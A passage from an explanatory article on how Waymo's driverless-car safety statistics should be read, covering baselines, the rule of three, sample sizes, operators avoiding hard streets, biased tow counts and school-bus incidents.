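Others think the average driver is the wrong standard, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Streetsblog USA called the human bar "way too low" in a headline. If sober, attentive drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's reduction against them would be 64%. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in simulation but says nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover, so it can't calculate their crash rate. It is easier to compare Waymo with drivers of newer cars.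 *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars.

Even the independent study relied on Waymo for mileage data. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Lin and colleagues describe the general problem that the company with the best data also has an interest in the result.

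Company-written crash reports can also bias an analysis. Jang had a language model read the reports and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model, following the companies' wording, identified only 7 of them.

### Rare harms in small groups

Waymo's figures list pedestrians and cyclists separately but don't break pedestrians down by age or wheelchair use. Suppose that 5 of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected with human drivers would have injured a child. If all 7 of Waymo's pedestrian crashes had injured children, the risk to children would have risen by 40% even though total pedestrian crashes fell by 93%. There is no evidence that this happened, but we can't rule it out from the total alone.

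The usual way to deal with a count of zero is the rule of three. If the true probability of harm in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A system that has passed 300 children without hitting one could therefore still have a true rate of 1 hit per 100 children passed. The same rule works for miles travelled when harms are rare.

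By June 2026, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in three of its cities. Its page reports a 100% reduction for each, but the upper bounds are very different.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the data show that Waymo's rate is at least 70% below the human one. In Atlanta, Waymo could be worse than human drivers, since average drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over that distance and would have had none about 15% of the time. (These are one-sided bounds. The top of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/*n*.)

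Differences in deaths are even harder to test for. If human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. Lin and colleagues also put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles, and Waymo says it has not driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes. For a group that suffers 2% of those deaths, the fleet would need to drive 15 billion miles. Waymo probably drove a little over 100 million miles in the seven months that Understanding AI reviewed. At that pace, 15 billion miles would take almost 90 years, though the fleet is growing.

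Comparing two groups also requires data from many crashes. Suppose two groups of pedestrians have equal exposure, but cars hit one group twice as often. An analyst needs about 70 crashes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo has had 7 pedestrian injury crashes, so at its current crash rate it would need to drive about 2.6 billion miles to reach 70.

Testers use substitutes such as near misses, staged crossings and simulation so that they don't have to wait for enough injuries to accumulate. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Simulations can include as many children or wheelchair users as the tester wants, but the results are reliable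 only if the simulated sensors miss these people as often as real sensors do.

### When the numbers improve and the harm doesn't

An operator can lower its crash rate by avoiding difficult places. Suppose people in a city want to travel 90 million miles on easy streets and 50 million on hard ones. The operator's fleet has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on easy streets and 4 on hard ones. Human drivers have 2 on easy streets and 6 on hard ones, and they drive whatever miles the fleet doesn't. The operator then moves most of its cars to the easy streets.

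| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet's miles on easy streets | 50 million | 90 million |
| Fleet's miles on hard streets | 50 million | 10 million |
| Fleet's injury crashes per million miles | 2.25 | 0.85 |
| Reduction compared with human drivers on the same streets | 44% | 65% |
| Fleet's injury crashes | 225 | 85 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes | 80 | 240 |
| All injury crashes | 305 | 325 |

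The fleet's crash rate falls by 62% although its software hasn't changed, and the city has 20 more injury crashes. Comparing the fleet with human drivers on the same streets doesn't solve the problem, because the fleet's advantage over them is larger on easy streets. An analyst could avoid the problem by weighting the crash rate on each type of street by how much people want to travel there, which gives 1.75 crashes per million miles both before and after.

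The same thing can happen with people. A taxi service that often turns down passengers who need time to board will have few boarding injuries among them. Reporting refused trips and waiting times alongside injuries would show this. Waymo says its mix of driving largely follows demand, but Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance, so demand elsewhere doesn't appear in the data.

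Some measures of severity also depend on things other than harm. Researchers often treat a crash as serious if a tow truck removed a vehicle. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did, even though the driverless car was usually stationary. Operators send a truck for any car that can't resume driving by itself, however light the damage. Counting every tow made reversing crashes look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

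Other dangers don't appear in injury figures until someone gets hurt. CBS News reported that the NTSB was investigating Waymo cars that had failed to yield to school buses. Passing a stopped bus usually injures nobody, so it barely affects the injury rate, but the children getting on and off bear nearly all the risk. Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters in February that federal agencies were looking into those incidents and into a Waymo car that had struck a child near a school. In written testimony for a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo cited its low rate of serious crashes. That rate is an average, so it could be low even if the cars posed a high risk to children.

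A rate per mile also doesn't account for what the trip replaced. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a Waymo trip greatly reduces risk if it replaces an average car journey, but if the passenger would otherwise have stayed at home, it adds risk, including to pedestrians who gain nothing from it.
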